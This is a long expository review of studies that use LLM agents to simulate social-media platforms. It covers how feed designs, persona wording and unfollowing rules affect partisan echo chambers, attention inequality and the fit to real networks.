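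The **bridging** version scored the text of each post for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, and favoured posts with high scores. The 2023 bridging feed instead counted likes from opponents, so the two feeds test different ideas. The E–I index rose to −0.74, the largest improvement among the six changes, but this should be read with some caution because one of the five baseline runs also reached −0.74. The share of ties crossing party lines rose from about 8% to 13%. Bridging was also the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention. But it slightly increased inequality, because a small set of high-scoring posts took the available places.

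**Hidden counts.** When repost and follower counts were hidden, agents reposted more and accepted more offers to follow other users, and the average number of followers rose from 6.9 to 8.4. Baseline agents often cited follower counts as evidence of an author's influence, so the counts had apparently discouraged them from following less popular authors. The party divide, inequality and partisan advantage hardly changed.

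When agents decided whether to follow an author without seeing the author's biography, they accepted somewhat fewer offers, and the structure of the network stayed much the same.

Larooij and Törnberg made these changes more extreme than a commercial platform would plausibly accept, and they treat the effects as upper bounds on what such changes could achieve in reality. The effects are upper bounds only if agents respond to a feed at least as readily as people do. If the agents are more partisan than the people they represent, a feed that shows them opponents' posts will look less effective in the simulation than it would be with people. The feed changes also affected at most half of the posts an agent saw.

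### The feedback between reposting and following

Larooij and Törnberg trace all three patterns to a loop in which reposts introduce users to new accounts and so build the follow network. People tend to repost what provokes a reaction, especially if it agrees with their politics, so emotional and partisan posts drive this loop. Those reactions determine who becomes visible and gains followers.

In this explanation, partisan authors gain a little more attention each round, accounts that already have followers attract more, and users see more and more posts from their own side. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie more in the architecture of social media than in its algorithms, and that improving online debate would require a different basic design. They add that the cycle would have been hard to study without language models, because it involves both network structure and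 the meaning of posts.

The emotional part of this explanation comes from earlier research on people, including studies of outrage and hostility on social media. The simulation's reported measures cover party ties, partisanship and attention, but not the emotional tone of reposted posts. Agents could have produced the same results by reposting calm posts that matched their politics.

### What the feed contributed and what the agents contributed

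In the baseline, the program fills half of every feed with strangers' posts, favouring those with more reposts. Larooij and Törnberg call this a proxy for algorithmic amplification, and they describe the chronological version as removing algorithmic recommendations. This contradicts their statement that the problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Their narrower claim elsewhere, that the platform lacks complex recommendation algorithms, is accurate.

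The engagement rule directly creates preferential attachment, because posts with more reposts are shown more and so get reposted more. Replacing it with a chronological rule cut the top account's followers by almost three-quarters, which supports the common view that ranking by engagement concentrates attention. The inequality coefficient was still 0.51, well above the 0.21 that random choice would give. The remaining inequality could come from the visible follower counts, the spread of posts through the follow network, or a taste shared by agents that all run on the same language model.

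Hiding the counts while keeping the engagement rule had little effect. This suggests that popularity fed on itself much more because popular posts got more places in agents' feeds than because agents copied choices they could see were popular. Displayed counts had large effects in the earlier experiments with names and songs, but there the agents had little other information to base their choices on. Larooij and Törnberg did not combine a chronological feed with hidden counts, which would have shown how much inequality remains without either mechanism.

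The party divide survived every change to the feed, so within the simulation it does not require a ranking algorithm. But the same evidence weakens the explanation that feedback between the network and the feed causes the divide. Michailidis and colleagues ran the platform with a feed of the ten most recent posts. As they describe it, this feed does not depend on whom an agent follows, so the network cannot affect what agents see. They report results consistent with those from a feed that favours the opposing party, where agents with full personas formed virtually no cross-party ties. The divide therefore seems to come from the agents' choices, without needing a cycle in which the network reinforces itself.

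An agent makes two choices before it forms a tie, first whether to repost a post and then whether to accept the offer to follow its author. Two moderate preferences in a row can produce a deep divide. With two parties of equal size, 92 ties within a party for every 8 across is a ratio of 11.5 to 1, which two successive filters could produce if each favoured the agent's own side by 3.4 to 1. Most of the filtering seems to happen at the repost. When the program showed agents more posts by opponents, they accepted 77.1% of offers, slightly more than in the baseline. If they had been reposting opponents and then refusing to follow them, the rate should have fallen. Filtering at the repost would also explain why hiding biographies made so little difference, since the post an agent has just reposted already reveals something about its author's views.

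These preferences plausibly come from the language model itself. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose friends from lists of personas, with no platform, the party divide was equivalent to an E–I index of −0.82, almost the same as the −0.84 here. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but Chang and colleagues' result shows that a divide this deep can appear without posts, feeds or reposts. Michailidis and colleagues found that deleting a few partisan statements from the personas brought the share of cross-party ties much closer to that of real Twitter networks.

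Agents can add ties but never remove them, which also affects the results. An account that becomes popular early can never lose followers, even if it later posts things they dislike. Allowing agents to unfollow accounts could change the party divide in either direction. They might drop the few opponents they had followed, which would deepen the divide, or drop accounts on their own side that post nothing of interest, which would raise the share of ties that cross party lines.

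### Limits and later work

Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point for further research, not definitive conclusions. They note that language models are black boxes with biases from their training, and that generative simulations are even harder to calibrate against real data than rule-based ones. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a separate review by the same two researchers, examines this problem. They built their minimal platform to reproduce well-known patterns, not to match measured distributions. It can suggest mechanisms but cannot show that they operate on real platforms, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

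The simulation also did not model the users' experience. Earlier research suggests that people often use a platform less when its feed is chronological, and *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites trials of such feeds that researchers ran with the platforms. A simulated agent acts whenever the program picks it, so it cannot get bored or leave. The steady rates of posting and reposting under the chronological feed are therefore not evidence that real users would stay as active.

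Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, used a rule-based model, without a language model, to study what happens when people can leave a community. Its users have no preference for like-minded company and leave only when almost everyone around them disagrees with them. Each departure makes the community more uniform, which can push out the next dissenter, so a small initial imbalance can make a mixed community nearly homogeneous. Under some conditions, a personalised feed reduced the separation, because users who saw more posts they agreed with were less dissatisfied and stayed. As an illustration, Törnberg found that members of a Reddit forum were more likely to leave if their language was further from the forum's typical language.

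Like the 2025 simulation, this model supports the conclusion that echo chambers do not require a personalising algorithm, but its echo chambers form through a mechanism that the earlier platform could not include.

A direct test of the claim about architecture would have to change the architecture. The six interventions changed the ranking of posts and the information displayed, but in every version an agent could follow someone only after reposting them. A version that let agents follow someone without reposting them, or that had no reposts, would show whether the link between the two actions matters. In their checklist for such studies, Michailidis and colleagues, who include Törnberg, say that researchers who draw conclusions about a platform's architecture should vary the architecture and keep the personas fixed.

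*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) describes an agent-based simulation that runs each of four architectures, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, with a chronological feed and with a popularity-based one. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the feed, which can't be done on real platforms because each comes with its own combination of the two.

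## The same platform with partisan statements removed

Michailidis and colleagues changed only the descriptions of the agents on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. They deleted partisan sentences in stages to find out how much each kind contributed to the party divide.

### From survey answers to instructions

As in the original experiment, each agent stands for a respondent to the 2020 American National Election Study. A program turns the respondent's answers into short sentences. One persona is a married 32-year-old woman from California who works as a data analyst and likes wine tasting and podcasting. She considers herself "slightly liberal" and thinks health care, government and race relations are the country's most important problems. She is "a strong Democrat" and voted for Joe Biden. She loves Democrats, scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association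 and Christian fundamentalists.

The love and hate lists come from respondents' ratings of parties and groups on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A rating of 90 or more becomes "You love", a rating of 10 or less becomes "You hate", and anything in between produces no sentence. A respondent who gives the National Rifle Association 10 gets the same sentence as one who gives it 0, and a respondent who gives it 11 gets none.

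Michailidis and colleagues removed three sets of these sentences in turn. The first version omitted the love and hate lists, the second also omitted the statement of party identity, and the third also omitted the past vote. The third version still included the agent's ideology, the issues it cared about, its demographics and its hobbies, so the woman from California remained slightly liberal and worried about health care.

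Each agent has a private persona and a public biography. The persona goes into every prompt and guides what the agent reposts, shares and follows. A language model writes the biography from the full persona, in at most 140 characters, and other agents see it when they decide whether to follow the agent. Michailidis and colleagues first deleted the partisan sentences from the biographies alone, and then from both texts.

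Michailidis and colleagues ran each version ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps per run. Each agent therefore had about ten turns, half as many as in the original experiment. They used GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. Because GPT-5.4 mini was expensive, its runs had only 200 agents and 2,000 steps, which also gives about ten turns per agent. The results below come from GPT-4o mini with the feed that favours posts by opponents. They report consistent results for the other models and for a chronological feed.

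### Polarised before the first post

Before the agents saw any posts, they answered a questionnaire about affective polarisation, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. They rated both parties from 0 to 100. They judged whether each party's members were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, and could answer "don't know". They also said whether they would follow members of each party, and people who loved or hated its leader. The program sent each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

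With full personas, the gap between agents' ratings of the two parties was about 15 points larger than in the survey answers behind those personas. *Rooting for the same team* (Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna, 2023) reports an average gap of 56.3 points among Americans in 2020 on a similar measure, so the agents overstated the gap by roughly a quarter.

The error is odd because the full persona already contains a rough version of the answer, since its love and hate lists come from the same ratings that the questionnaire asks for. Part of the exaggeration may come from converting those ratings into words. If a respondent rated her own party 90 and the other party 10, her gap was 80, but the persona records only that she loves one and hates the other. A model could easily translate that back into 100 and 0, a gap of 100.

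Deleting the lists reduced the average gap to the survey's value but barely changed the judgements of character. With full personas, all Democratic agents described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. These judgements softened only when the personas also lacked the statement of party identity. Agents' stated willingness to follow opponents showed the same pattern.

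| Sentences removed | Gap in party ratings | Judgements of character | Cross-party ties in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 15 points above the survey | Almost uniformly partisan | Virtually none |
| Love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lists and party identity | Below the survey | Less partisan | Republican agents approach the rate among legislators |
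| Lists, party identity and past vote | Below the survey | Less partisan | Democratic agents approach it too |

Each kind of sentence most affected the questions it resembled. Sentences about warmth changed the warmth ratings, and sentences about group membership changed how agents judged the groups. A researcher who checked only the party ratings would have stopped at the second row, where the agents' feelings looked accurate on average but they still refused to follow anyone from the other side.

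### Private personas and public biographies

When partisan sentences were deleted only from the public biographies, agents still followed mainly members of their own party, and the small shifts in the other network measures were not statistically significant. This agrees with Larooij and Törnberg's finding that hiding the biographies altogether had little effect.

When Michailidis and colleagues also edited the private personas, the E–I index rose significantly. The largest shift came when they removed both the love and hate lists and the party statement. The correlation between an agent's partisanship and the number of reposts it received also weakened, but clustering did not change significantly.

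The weaker correlation results partly from the design. The researchers computed partisanship from each respondent's ratings of the two parties, which are also a source of the love and hate lists. Without the lists, an agent whose respondent rated the parties 95 and 5 can have the same persona as one whose respondent rated them 80 and 20. The agents then have less to make them behave differently, so their partisanship scores are less predictive of how others treat them.

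Michailidis and colleagues conclude that private personas matter more than how agents perceive each other. But a private persona also shapes the posts an agent writes. Other agents can still recognise a strong Democrat from her comments on the news if only her biography changes, whereas changing the private personas makes every agent both a less partisan reader and a less partisan author. The experiment therefore cannot show whether ties crossed party lines because agents had become more tolerant or because the posts contained less to object to. Giving full personas to half of the population and reduced ones to the rest would help separate the two explanations.

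### Which real network should a simulation match?

*The national network of US state legislators on Twitter* (2024) is the main benchmark for cross-party ties. Gopal, Kim and colleagues mapped 159,346 follows among 4,108 state legislators in the summer of 2020 and found that 21.5% crossed party lines, an E–I index of −0.57. Michailidis and colleagues overstate the change in their own network when they describe it as moving towards "almost full integration", because random ties between two parties of equal size would cross party lines half the time.

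Only 6.4% of the legislators' follows crossed state lines, so most ties connected politicians from the same state, who have to work together whatever their party. Gopal and colleagues found that sharing a party affected following less within a state than across states. Working together would raise the share of cross-party ties, while politicians' stronger partisanship would lower it, so it is unclear how ordinary users would compare.

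The benchmark also depends on which kind of tie is measured. Among the same legislators, only 9.5% of retweets crossed party lines, equivalent to an E–I index of −0.81. This is arguably the closer comparison, because an agent on the simulated platform can follow someone only after reposting one of their posts. Larooij and Törnberg reported a similar index of −0.84 for their original agents, whose full personas produced about 8% cross-party ties. In the later experiment, full personas produced virtually none. Against the retweet benchmark, the original network looks fairly realistic and the later one too divided.

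*Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks* (Halberstam and Knight, 2016) provides a second benchmark. Halberstam and Knight studied 2.2 million Twitter users who followed at least one candidate for the House of Representatives in 2012, and classed them as liberal or conservative by which party's candidates they followed more. Within this network, conservatives made up 33% of the accounts that liberals followed, and liberals made up 20% of the accounts that conservatives followed.

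Michailidis and colleagues compared these figures with their questionnaire results. With all three layers removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents were willing to follow a member of the other party, against 33% and 20% in the Twitter data. But the two measures differ, because a liberal who follows 67 liberals and 33 conservatives contributes 33% to Halberstam and Knight's figure, yet would answer yes if asked whether she would follow a conservative. The follows that agents made during the simulation are more comparable to the Twitter data. On that comparison too, removing the lists and the party statement improved the results most, and no version matched every benchmark.

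The gap between 33% and 20% is also weak evidence of which side is more open. Conservatives made up 64% of Halberstam and Knight's sample, so random following would have given liberals 64% conservative contacts and conservatives 36% liberal ones. Liberals followed about half as many opponents as chance would predict, and conservatives slightly more than half. The simulation resembles Twitter only superficially, because its Republican agents became more reluctant than its Democratic agents to follow opponents as the researchers deleted more sentences, even when the question was hypothetical and group size could not affect the answer.

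### People also prefer their own side

People who share a party often share a region, an age group or a set of friends too, so observed networks cannot show how much people care about party itself. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of party in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*. They created eight human-looking accounts that were nearly identical apart from the party they supported and how strongly they supported it. They then randomly assigned 842 Twitter users to be followed by one of the accounts and recorded who followed back.

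Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other, a difference of about nine percentage points. Democrats and Republicans showed this preference equally, unlike the agents with reduced personas. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) found the same preference in two more field experiments, again with no difference between the parties in following back.

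The participants in the first experiment had all retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, so they were more political than most users. Twitter also stopped the accounts from following more people after two days, well short of the planned 6,000. Even so, the experiment measures preference between strangers, which the network benchmarks do not. If users see equal numbers of accounts from each party and follow their own side three times as often, 25% of their new ties cross party lines, for an E–I index of −0.50. Agents that form virtually no cross-party ties are far more partisan. Agents with no preference would be unrealistic too, so removing partisan sentences until the divide disappears would not make a simulation more accurate.

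### Salience and the soccer test

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration comes from salience, or how prominent a topic is in someone's mind. A survey asks for opinions even on topics the respondent never thinks about. It may record that a respondent dislikes the National Rifle Association, but not that she thinks about it only twice a year. The persona then presents this dislike to the model on every turn, even when the agent is choosing between headlines about films and recipes.

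The language model also weights each statement based on the text, and it may give explicit partisan statements too much weight. Telling it to ignore politics may not help, since Michailidis and colleagues cite research in which telling a model to avoid a topic made the topic more prominent. Another remedy is to leave politics out of the persona altogether, as Törnberg and colleagues did for some agents in 2023.

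*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, recommended enriching personas with material from outside surveys. The later study tried a simple version of this by giving half of the agents the sentence "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". If non-political interests diluted the political ones, the party divide should have shrunk.

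It did not shrink in any version of the persona. The divide between soccer lovers and soccer haters grew as the researchers removed political sentences, but it levelled off quickly and never came close to the party divide. Michailidis and colleagues see this as consistent with salience, because the remaining sentences have more influence when the political ones are removed.

The evidence that salience causes the divide is mixed. If sentences compete for the model's attention, adding one should weaken the others at least slightly, but the researchers detected no such effect. One sentence about soccer may be too little to compete with a set of political ones, especially on a platform where agents comment on the news. The model may also treat party as useful information about whom a person would follow, without giving it undue prominence. A more direct test would keep the same political facts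 in the persona but show them to the model only when a post concerns politics. If salience is the cause, the divide should shrink even though the agent's opinions stay the same.

Politics can also weaken the effect of other shared loyalties among people. Ajzenman and colleagues ran a field experiment on Brazilian Twitter around the 2022 presidential election, using accounts that displayed a football club, a preferred candidate or both. When an account showed no political preference, supporting the same club as a user raised the chance of a follow-back by 13.4 percentage points. When the account also showed a candidate, this increase fell to 8.5 points if the account and user agreed on politics and 4.3 points if they disagreed.

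Among the Brazilians, as in the simulation, soccer mattered more when politics was not visible, so that part of the agents' behaviour may not be an artefact. But supporting the same club still helped to connect Brazilians with opposing politics, whereas the soccer sentence left the agents' party divide unchanged. The comparison is loose, since loving soccer is a much weaker bond than supporting the same club.

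### Reporting how personas were made

Michailidis and colleagues end with eight recommendations for researchers who use personas. Researchers should publish the exact text and the rules that produced it, which here include the cut-offs of 10 and 90 that determine who "hates" whom. They should also report private personas and public biographies separately, and state which sentences they intend as instructions and which as background.

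Other items concern testing. Researchers should remove parts of the persona one at a time and in combination, and reword it without changing its content. They should repeat the experiment with several models and report the size of an effect as well as its direction. They should also compare the results with several findings about people and report the mismatches. The last item, on varying the component a conclusion is about, applies to claims about platforms as much as personas.

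The researchers warn against using this procedure to search for the correct persona. Deleting sentences until the simulated network reached 21.5% cross-party ties would produce agents less hostile to the other party than the survey respondents were. Because the match would come from tuning, it would give no assurance about how the agents respond to a new feed. Michailidis and colleagues suggest drawing personas from interviews instead, in which people mostly bring up what matters to them.

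### What remains of the claim about architecture

Michailidis and colleagues' results show that a deep party divide on this platform is poor evidence for Larooij and Törnberg's suggestion that echo chambers are rooted in the architecture of social media. The rules for posting, reposting and following were the same in all their runs, but changing a few sentences of text greatly changed the depth of the divide. The agents were also polarised before they interacted, so the platform cannot have created their hostility.

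The platform's architecture may still matter, because every version used the same rules and the comparison would miss any effect those rules had on all of them. Requiring users to repost before following could well deepen a divide, because partisan preference then affects both choices. If people favoured their own side three to one at both steps, 10% of ties would cross party lines, compared with 25% if they could follow accounts directly. This assumes that reposting is as partisan as following back and that the second choice is independent of the first, neither of which the experiments establish.

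The findings about inequality are largely unaffected. Michailidis and colleagues did not report how unequally followers were distributed, and Larooij and Törnberg's chronological feed reduced inequality with the personas unchanged. The finding that the original interventions only weakly affected the party divide is less certain, because they were tested on such partisan agents. Michailidis and colleagues did not try the bridging feed with the reduced personas.

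*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes an echo-chamber simulation in which 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed AI regulation. The researchers varied features such as the size of the feed and how many past rounds agents remembered. Michailidis and colleagues report that changing the feed size could strengthen the echo chamber, while changing the memory length did not.

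## Unfollowing and the replacement of ties

Agents on Larooij and Törnberg's platform can never unfollow anyone, but people do so routinely. *Mining Unfollow Behavior in Large-Scale Online Social Networks via Spatial-Temporal Interaction* (2019) reports that 40% of 1.8 million users on the Chinese site Weibo unfollowed at least one account during one month in 2012. Only 2.53% of all ties broke, but the users who unfollowed anyone dropped about 15 accounts on average. An agent that can unfollow accounts has some control over which posts it sees next, and therefore over which posts might change its mind.

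In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which opinions and ties change together. They could run the same cycle on formulas or on a language model and compare the two.

### The cycle in equations

In the version with formulas, each user has an opinion between −1 (complete opposition) and +1 (strong support). It moves towards the opinions of the accounts the user follows:

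new opinion = opinion + (1/n) × Σ w × (followed account's opinion − opinion)

Here n is the number of accounts followed and w is the weight of each account's influence. A second formula measures how well two users suit each other:

compatibility = 1 − |difference between their opinions|

Compatibility is 1 for users who agree completely and −1 for users at opposite extremes. With probability p, the user then replaces the least compatible account it follows with the most compatible candidate. Gu and colleagues call this paired rewiring, and it keeps the number of ties constant.

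Suppose w is 0.3 and Ana, whose opinion is 0.6, follows Ben at 0.5, Carla at −0.2 and Dan at −0.8. Their differences from Ana's opinion are −0.1, −0.8 and −1.4, which add up to −2.3. Multiplying by 0.3 and dividing by 3 gives −0.23, so Ana moves to 0.37. Her compatibility with Dan is now −0.17, the lowest of the three, and she replaces him with Eva, whose opinion is 0.7.

If Ana had kept Dan, the next step would have moved her opinion by −0.161, to about 0.21. With Eva in his place, it moves by only −0.011, to about 0.36, so the replacement removes almost all of the pull. Following Eva accounts for part of this reduction. If Ana had dropped Dan without following anyone new, the pull would have been −0.066, because Carla would have been one of two accounts instead of one of three.

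### A language model in place of the formulas

In the other version, the program picks a random user at each step and shows them a few posts from their connections or from recommended accounts. A prompt replaces the opinion formula. It contains the topic, the user's recent posts and the posts they have just seen, and the model returns a stance label, such as pro, neutral or anti. The model also writes a realistic new post for that user in response to a separate prompt.

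If the program triggers rewiring, two more prompts replace the compatibility formula. In the unfollow prompt, the model sees the user's connections with their recent posts and chooses at most one to drop. In the follow prompt, it sees a list of candidates, by default five randomly chosen strangers, and must choose exactly one. The model isn't instructed to drop the account that disagrees most with the user, so it may drop one for being repetitive or off topic. The program decides when to rewire, using the same probability p.

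The model may answer "NONE" to the unfollow prompt, but it must always choose somebody to follow. An agent can therefore never shorten the list of accounts it follows, whereas a person tired of a crowded feed might do so.

### The fit to three real networks

Gu and colleagues tested both versions on English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, tweets about the war in Ukraine from August 2022, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. From each collection they kept about 1,000 highly active users, whom they found by repeatedly removing accounts with few connections until all the remaining accounts had many ties to each other. They ran each simulation for 2,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

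They ran five language models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2 72B. The table compares the formulas' results with the range of results across these models. The first four rows show the average error relative to the real network, so lower is better. Modularity measures how sharply a network divides into communities, and assortativity measures how far users connect to others who share their opinion. The last row shows how often a simulation gave the right new stance for users whose real stance changed, so higher is better.

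| Formulas vs language models | COVID-19 | Ukraine | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity error | 0.064 vs 0.026–0.029 | 0.035 vs 0.019–0.023 | 0.026 vs 0.016–0.024 |
| Clustering error | 0.021 vs 0.007–0.011 | 0.014 vs 0.007–0.017 | 0.015 vs 0.003–0.008 |
| Path length error | 0.295 vs 0.248–0.258 | 0.132 vs 0.051–0.068 | 0.017 vs 0.036–0.044 |
| Assortativity error | 0.070 vs 0.029–0.033 | 0.091 vs 0.077–0.084 | 0.002 vs 0.006–0.013 |
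| Stance accuracy | 33.7% vs 33.8–40.5% | 41.0% vs 39.4–45.7% | 39.6% vs 37.0–44.8% |

The language models did better on most network measures, most clearly for the vaccine debate. On Bluesky, however, the formulas had smaller errors for path length and assortativity, and even a baseline that rewired ties at random beat every language model on path length. Gu and colleagues suggest that simple rules can be enough for a stable community whose members mostly agree.

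The stance results are weaker. Random updating scored about 33%, as expected with three labels, and the language models beat the formulas in ten of the 15 comparisons. But a random choice between the two remaining labels for a user known to have changed stance would be right half the time, which is better than the best model's 45.7%. The measure also ignores users who kept their stance, so it doesn't penalize a simulation for wrongly changing theirs. Accuracy across all users was typically 80% to 90%, but Gu and colleagues point out that a model can reach that level by never changing anyone's stance.

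The untouched starting network would have been a useful baseline here too, to show how much the rewiring contributed. With 2,000 steps and about 1,000 users, each user gets about two turns. Gu and colleagues found that p = 0.03 fitted the Bluesky data best, which means about 60 rewirings in the whole run. A network that changes so little will still resemble its starting point.

The ties in these networks are retweets and reposts, not follows, so a real user counts as "unfollowing" someone when they stop retweeting them, perhaps because the news has moved on. The sample also leaves out occasional users and lurkers, who may drop accounts for different reasons than people at the centre of a heated debate.

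### How much depends on the model

Before using real data, Gu and colleagues ran the simulation on invented users, most of whom started near neutral on COVID-19 vaccines. Opinions split into opposing clusters with ChatGPT but drifted towards a mostly positive consensus with Gemini. This was partly because Gemini often wrote neutral or supportive posts for users whose score was −1, the most anti-vaccine position possible. Their followers therefore saw few anti-vaccine posts that could persuade them or lead them to unfollow someone. Gu and colleagues responded by giving the models real users' past posts instead of opinion scores.

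ChatGPT's polarising tendency did not appear with the real data. In the vaccine network, GPT-4o mini brought the main communities closer together over time, while the real communities stayed clearly apart. The contrast between the two companies' models therefore depends on the starting data as well as on the model.

To compare the models' decisions, Gu and colleagues recorded every rewiring prompt from one run and gave the same prompts to all five models. Any two models agreed on whom to unfollow in 58% to 74% of cases and on whom to follow in roughly 44% to 55%, but they agreed on both only about 30% of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, agreed most. Swapping the model can therefore change a large share of the ties even when the prompts are identical.

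The models could also give a short reason after each choice. A keyword program sorted these reasons into five kinds: the relationship itself, emotional tone, usefulness, moral values and the quality of the information. The reasons from OpenAI's model emphasized emotional tone, Mistral's emphasized usefulness and moral values, and Qwen's emphasized relationships more than the others did. For unfollowing, the models often cited repetitive or uninformative posts. Gu and colleagues think this explains the higher agreement, since redundancy is easier to spot than a stranger worth following.

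The sorting program partly builds in this result. It treats reasons such as spam, inactivity and misinformation as more plausible for unfollowing, and reasons such as reciprocity, positivity and novelty as more plausible for following. It discards tags that clearly clash with the action. The model may also invent its reasons. The unfollow prompt lists each account's ID and recent posts but not whether the account follows the user back, so a model that cites reciprocity has little evidence for it.

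### Does more rewiring separate people or mix them?

In the vaccine network, a higher rewiring probability p made modularity fall faster, so the communities became less distinct. Gu and colleagues compare a high p to strong platform intervention, such as reshuffling recommendations, and a low p to leaving users alone.

A well-known rule-based model suggests the opposite. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts with 100 users who have random opinions and are connected by 400 random ties. Each user sees ten recent messages and shifts its opinion towards the average of those within 0.4 of its own. With probability q, the user also picks one of the messages outside that range, unfollows whoever posted or reposted it, and follows somebody else.

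When Sasahara and colleagues switched off unfollowing, opinions could still split after a long time, but the network's structure did not change. When they switched off influence, like-minded users gradually clustered together without changing their minds. With both switched on, separate camps formed much sooner. This happened even when users chose replacements at random, because they eventually unfollowed replacements they disagreed with. Recommending like-minded accounts made the camps form more than twice as fast. When users instead followed the original posters of reposted messages, the network had about twice as many closed triangles of accounts, and a few accounts became very popular.

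Unfollowing works differently in this model than in Ana's case. With a tolerance of 0.4, Ana at 0.6 ignores Carla and Dan from the start and moves only towards Ben. Unfollowing Dan therefore makes room on her screen for messages that can influence her, rather than protecting her from his opinion. Gu and colleagues cite this model as the source of their equation baseline, but the formulas they give do not include a tolerance.

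The opposite findings probably come from differences in set-up. Sasahara and colleagues began with a random network, which had no camps to break up, while Gu and colleagues began with real networks that were already divided. In Sasahara's rule-based model, only disagreement triggers an unfollow. In Gu's model, the program triggers rewiring at random, and the agent must then follow one of five strangers. If Ana belongs to a community of 100 among 1,000 users, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five shares it, in which case she has to follow an outsider whichever one the model picks.

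The length of the runs also matters. Sasahara and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 100,000 steps, or about 1,000 turns per user, while users in the later study had two turns. With so few turns, agents rarely get the chance to reconsider a stranger they have just followed. The fall in modularity may therefore be an early stage of a process that would later separate users again.

Gu and colleagues varied how the program picked candidates. In the vaccine debate, the final modularity was 0.679 when it suggested the most distant accounts in the network, 0.689 for random accounts, 0.711 for friends of friends and 0.745 for the accounts with the most similar posts. They also report that suggesting friends of friends increased "stance polarization" the most and that suggesting distant accounts reduced it the most. Their measure is the gap between the shares of pro and anti posts, so it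 is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the population is split in half. A rise means that one side became more dominant, which most people would not call polarisation.

Sasahara and colleagues also compared their model with the retweets of 18,470 Twitter users before the 2010 US midterm elections. If the model runs long enough, it ends with no ties between the camps, unlike the real network. They therefore stopped it when its segregation matched the data, so that match is not evidence for the model. The simulated network also had a similar share of closed triangles and a similar pattern of opinion differences, which is better evidence because they did not use either one to decide when to stop.

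### Other ways to end a tie

Simulations that use language models often handle unfollowing with a simple rule. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, used 30 agents to prepare an artificial site for 122 human participants. At each of ten steps, every tie had a 5% chance of disappearing, whatever the two agents thought of each other, so about 40% of the initial ties would disappear.

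Random unfollowing can increase homophily even though it removes ties to opponents and allies at the same rate, because Donkers and Ziegler's agents are much more likely to form new ties with others who share their opinion. The rule gave the network some turnover with almost no computation. The agents' opinions were fixed, so unfollowing an account could not protect or change them. The rule suits a simulation that serves as the backdrop for an experiment on people, but it cannot help explain why users unfollow.

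In *DynamiX*, the program selects 200 core agents out of 10,000 at each step, based on their reach and the diversity of their followers' attitudes, and a language model decides whether each of them follows or unfollows anyone. The other 9,800 agents can unfollow too, but by formula. Every third step, each has a 5% chance of dropping the account with the highest score:

unfollow score = opinion difference / 2 + (1 − relative popularity) + one-way tie + (1 − trust)

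Every term runs from 0 to 1, and the one-way term is 1 if the account does not follow back. An account that agrees with Ana completely but does not follow her back scores 1 on the opinion and one-way terms combined. A mutual contact whose opinion is 1.6 away from hers scores 0.8. If the other terms are equal, Ana unfollows the account that agrees with her.

In a test on the debate over Xinjiang cotton, the average error in simulated public attitudes was 0.072 when ordinary agents had the default 5% probability of unfollowing, 0.109 when they never unfollowed, and 0.135 when the probability was 40%. Some unfollowing therefore improved the fit, but the default was chosen using this same test. In a separate run with 100,000 agents discussing euthanasia, the share with extreme attitudes rose by 41.3 percentage points over six steps when ties could change and by 36.7 when they could not. Most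 of the polarisation occurred without changes in the network, and the comparison does not separate the effect of unfollowing from that of new follows.

Other platforms, such as the one Orlando and colleagues used to test the friendship paradox, have no unfollow action. Adding the action to a menu may not lead agents to use it often. In the MOSAIC run that recorded agents' reasons, agents could unfollow at any time but did so only five times. A fixed probability of unfollowing guarantees that some ties end, but the researcher then sets the rate.

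### Why people unfollow

*Why Did They #Unfollow Me?* (2018) reports that an early Twitter study found 43% of active users unfollowed somebody within 51 days. Gu and colleagues' settings imply a wide range around this figure. With about two turns per user, the share of users who would replace an account is at most 6% at the best-fitting p for Bluesky, 33% at the COVID-19 value (0.2) and 63% at the Ukraine value (0.5). The comparison is only a rough check because the time spans and the kinds of tie differ.

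People's reasons for unfollowing are often not political. In the Twitter research, users dropped accounts that posted many tweets in a short time, wrote about uninteresting topics or shared mundane details of their lives. Myers and Leskovec (2014), in *The Bursty Dynamics of the Twitter Information Network*, found that accounts that tweeted too little or too much tended to lose more followers. Gu and colleagues' agents see a limited number of recent posts from each account, all on a single topic, so they have little evidence that an account posts very often or mostly about mundane things. The agents' complaints about repetitive content do resemble what people report.

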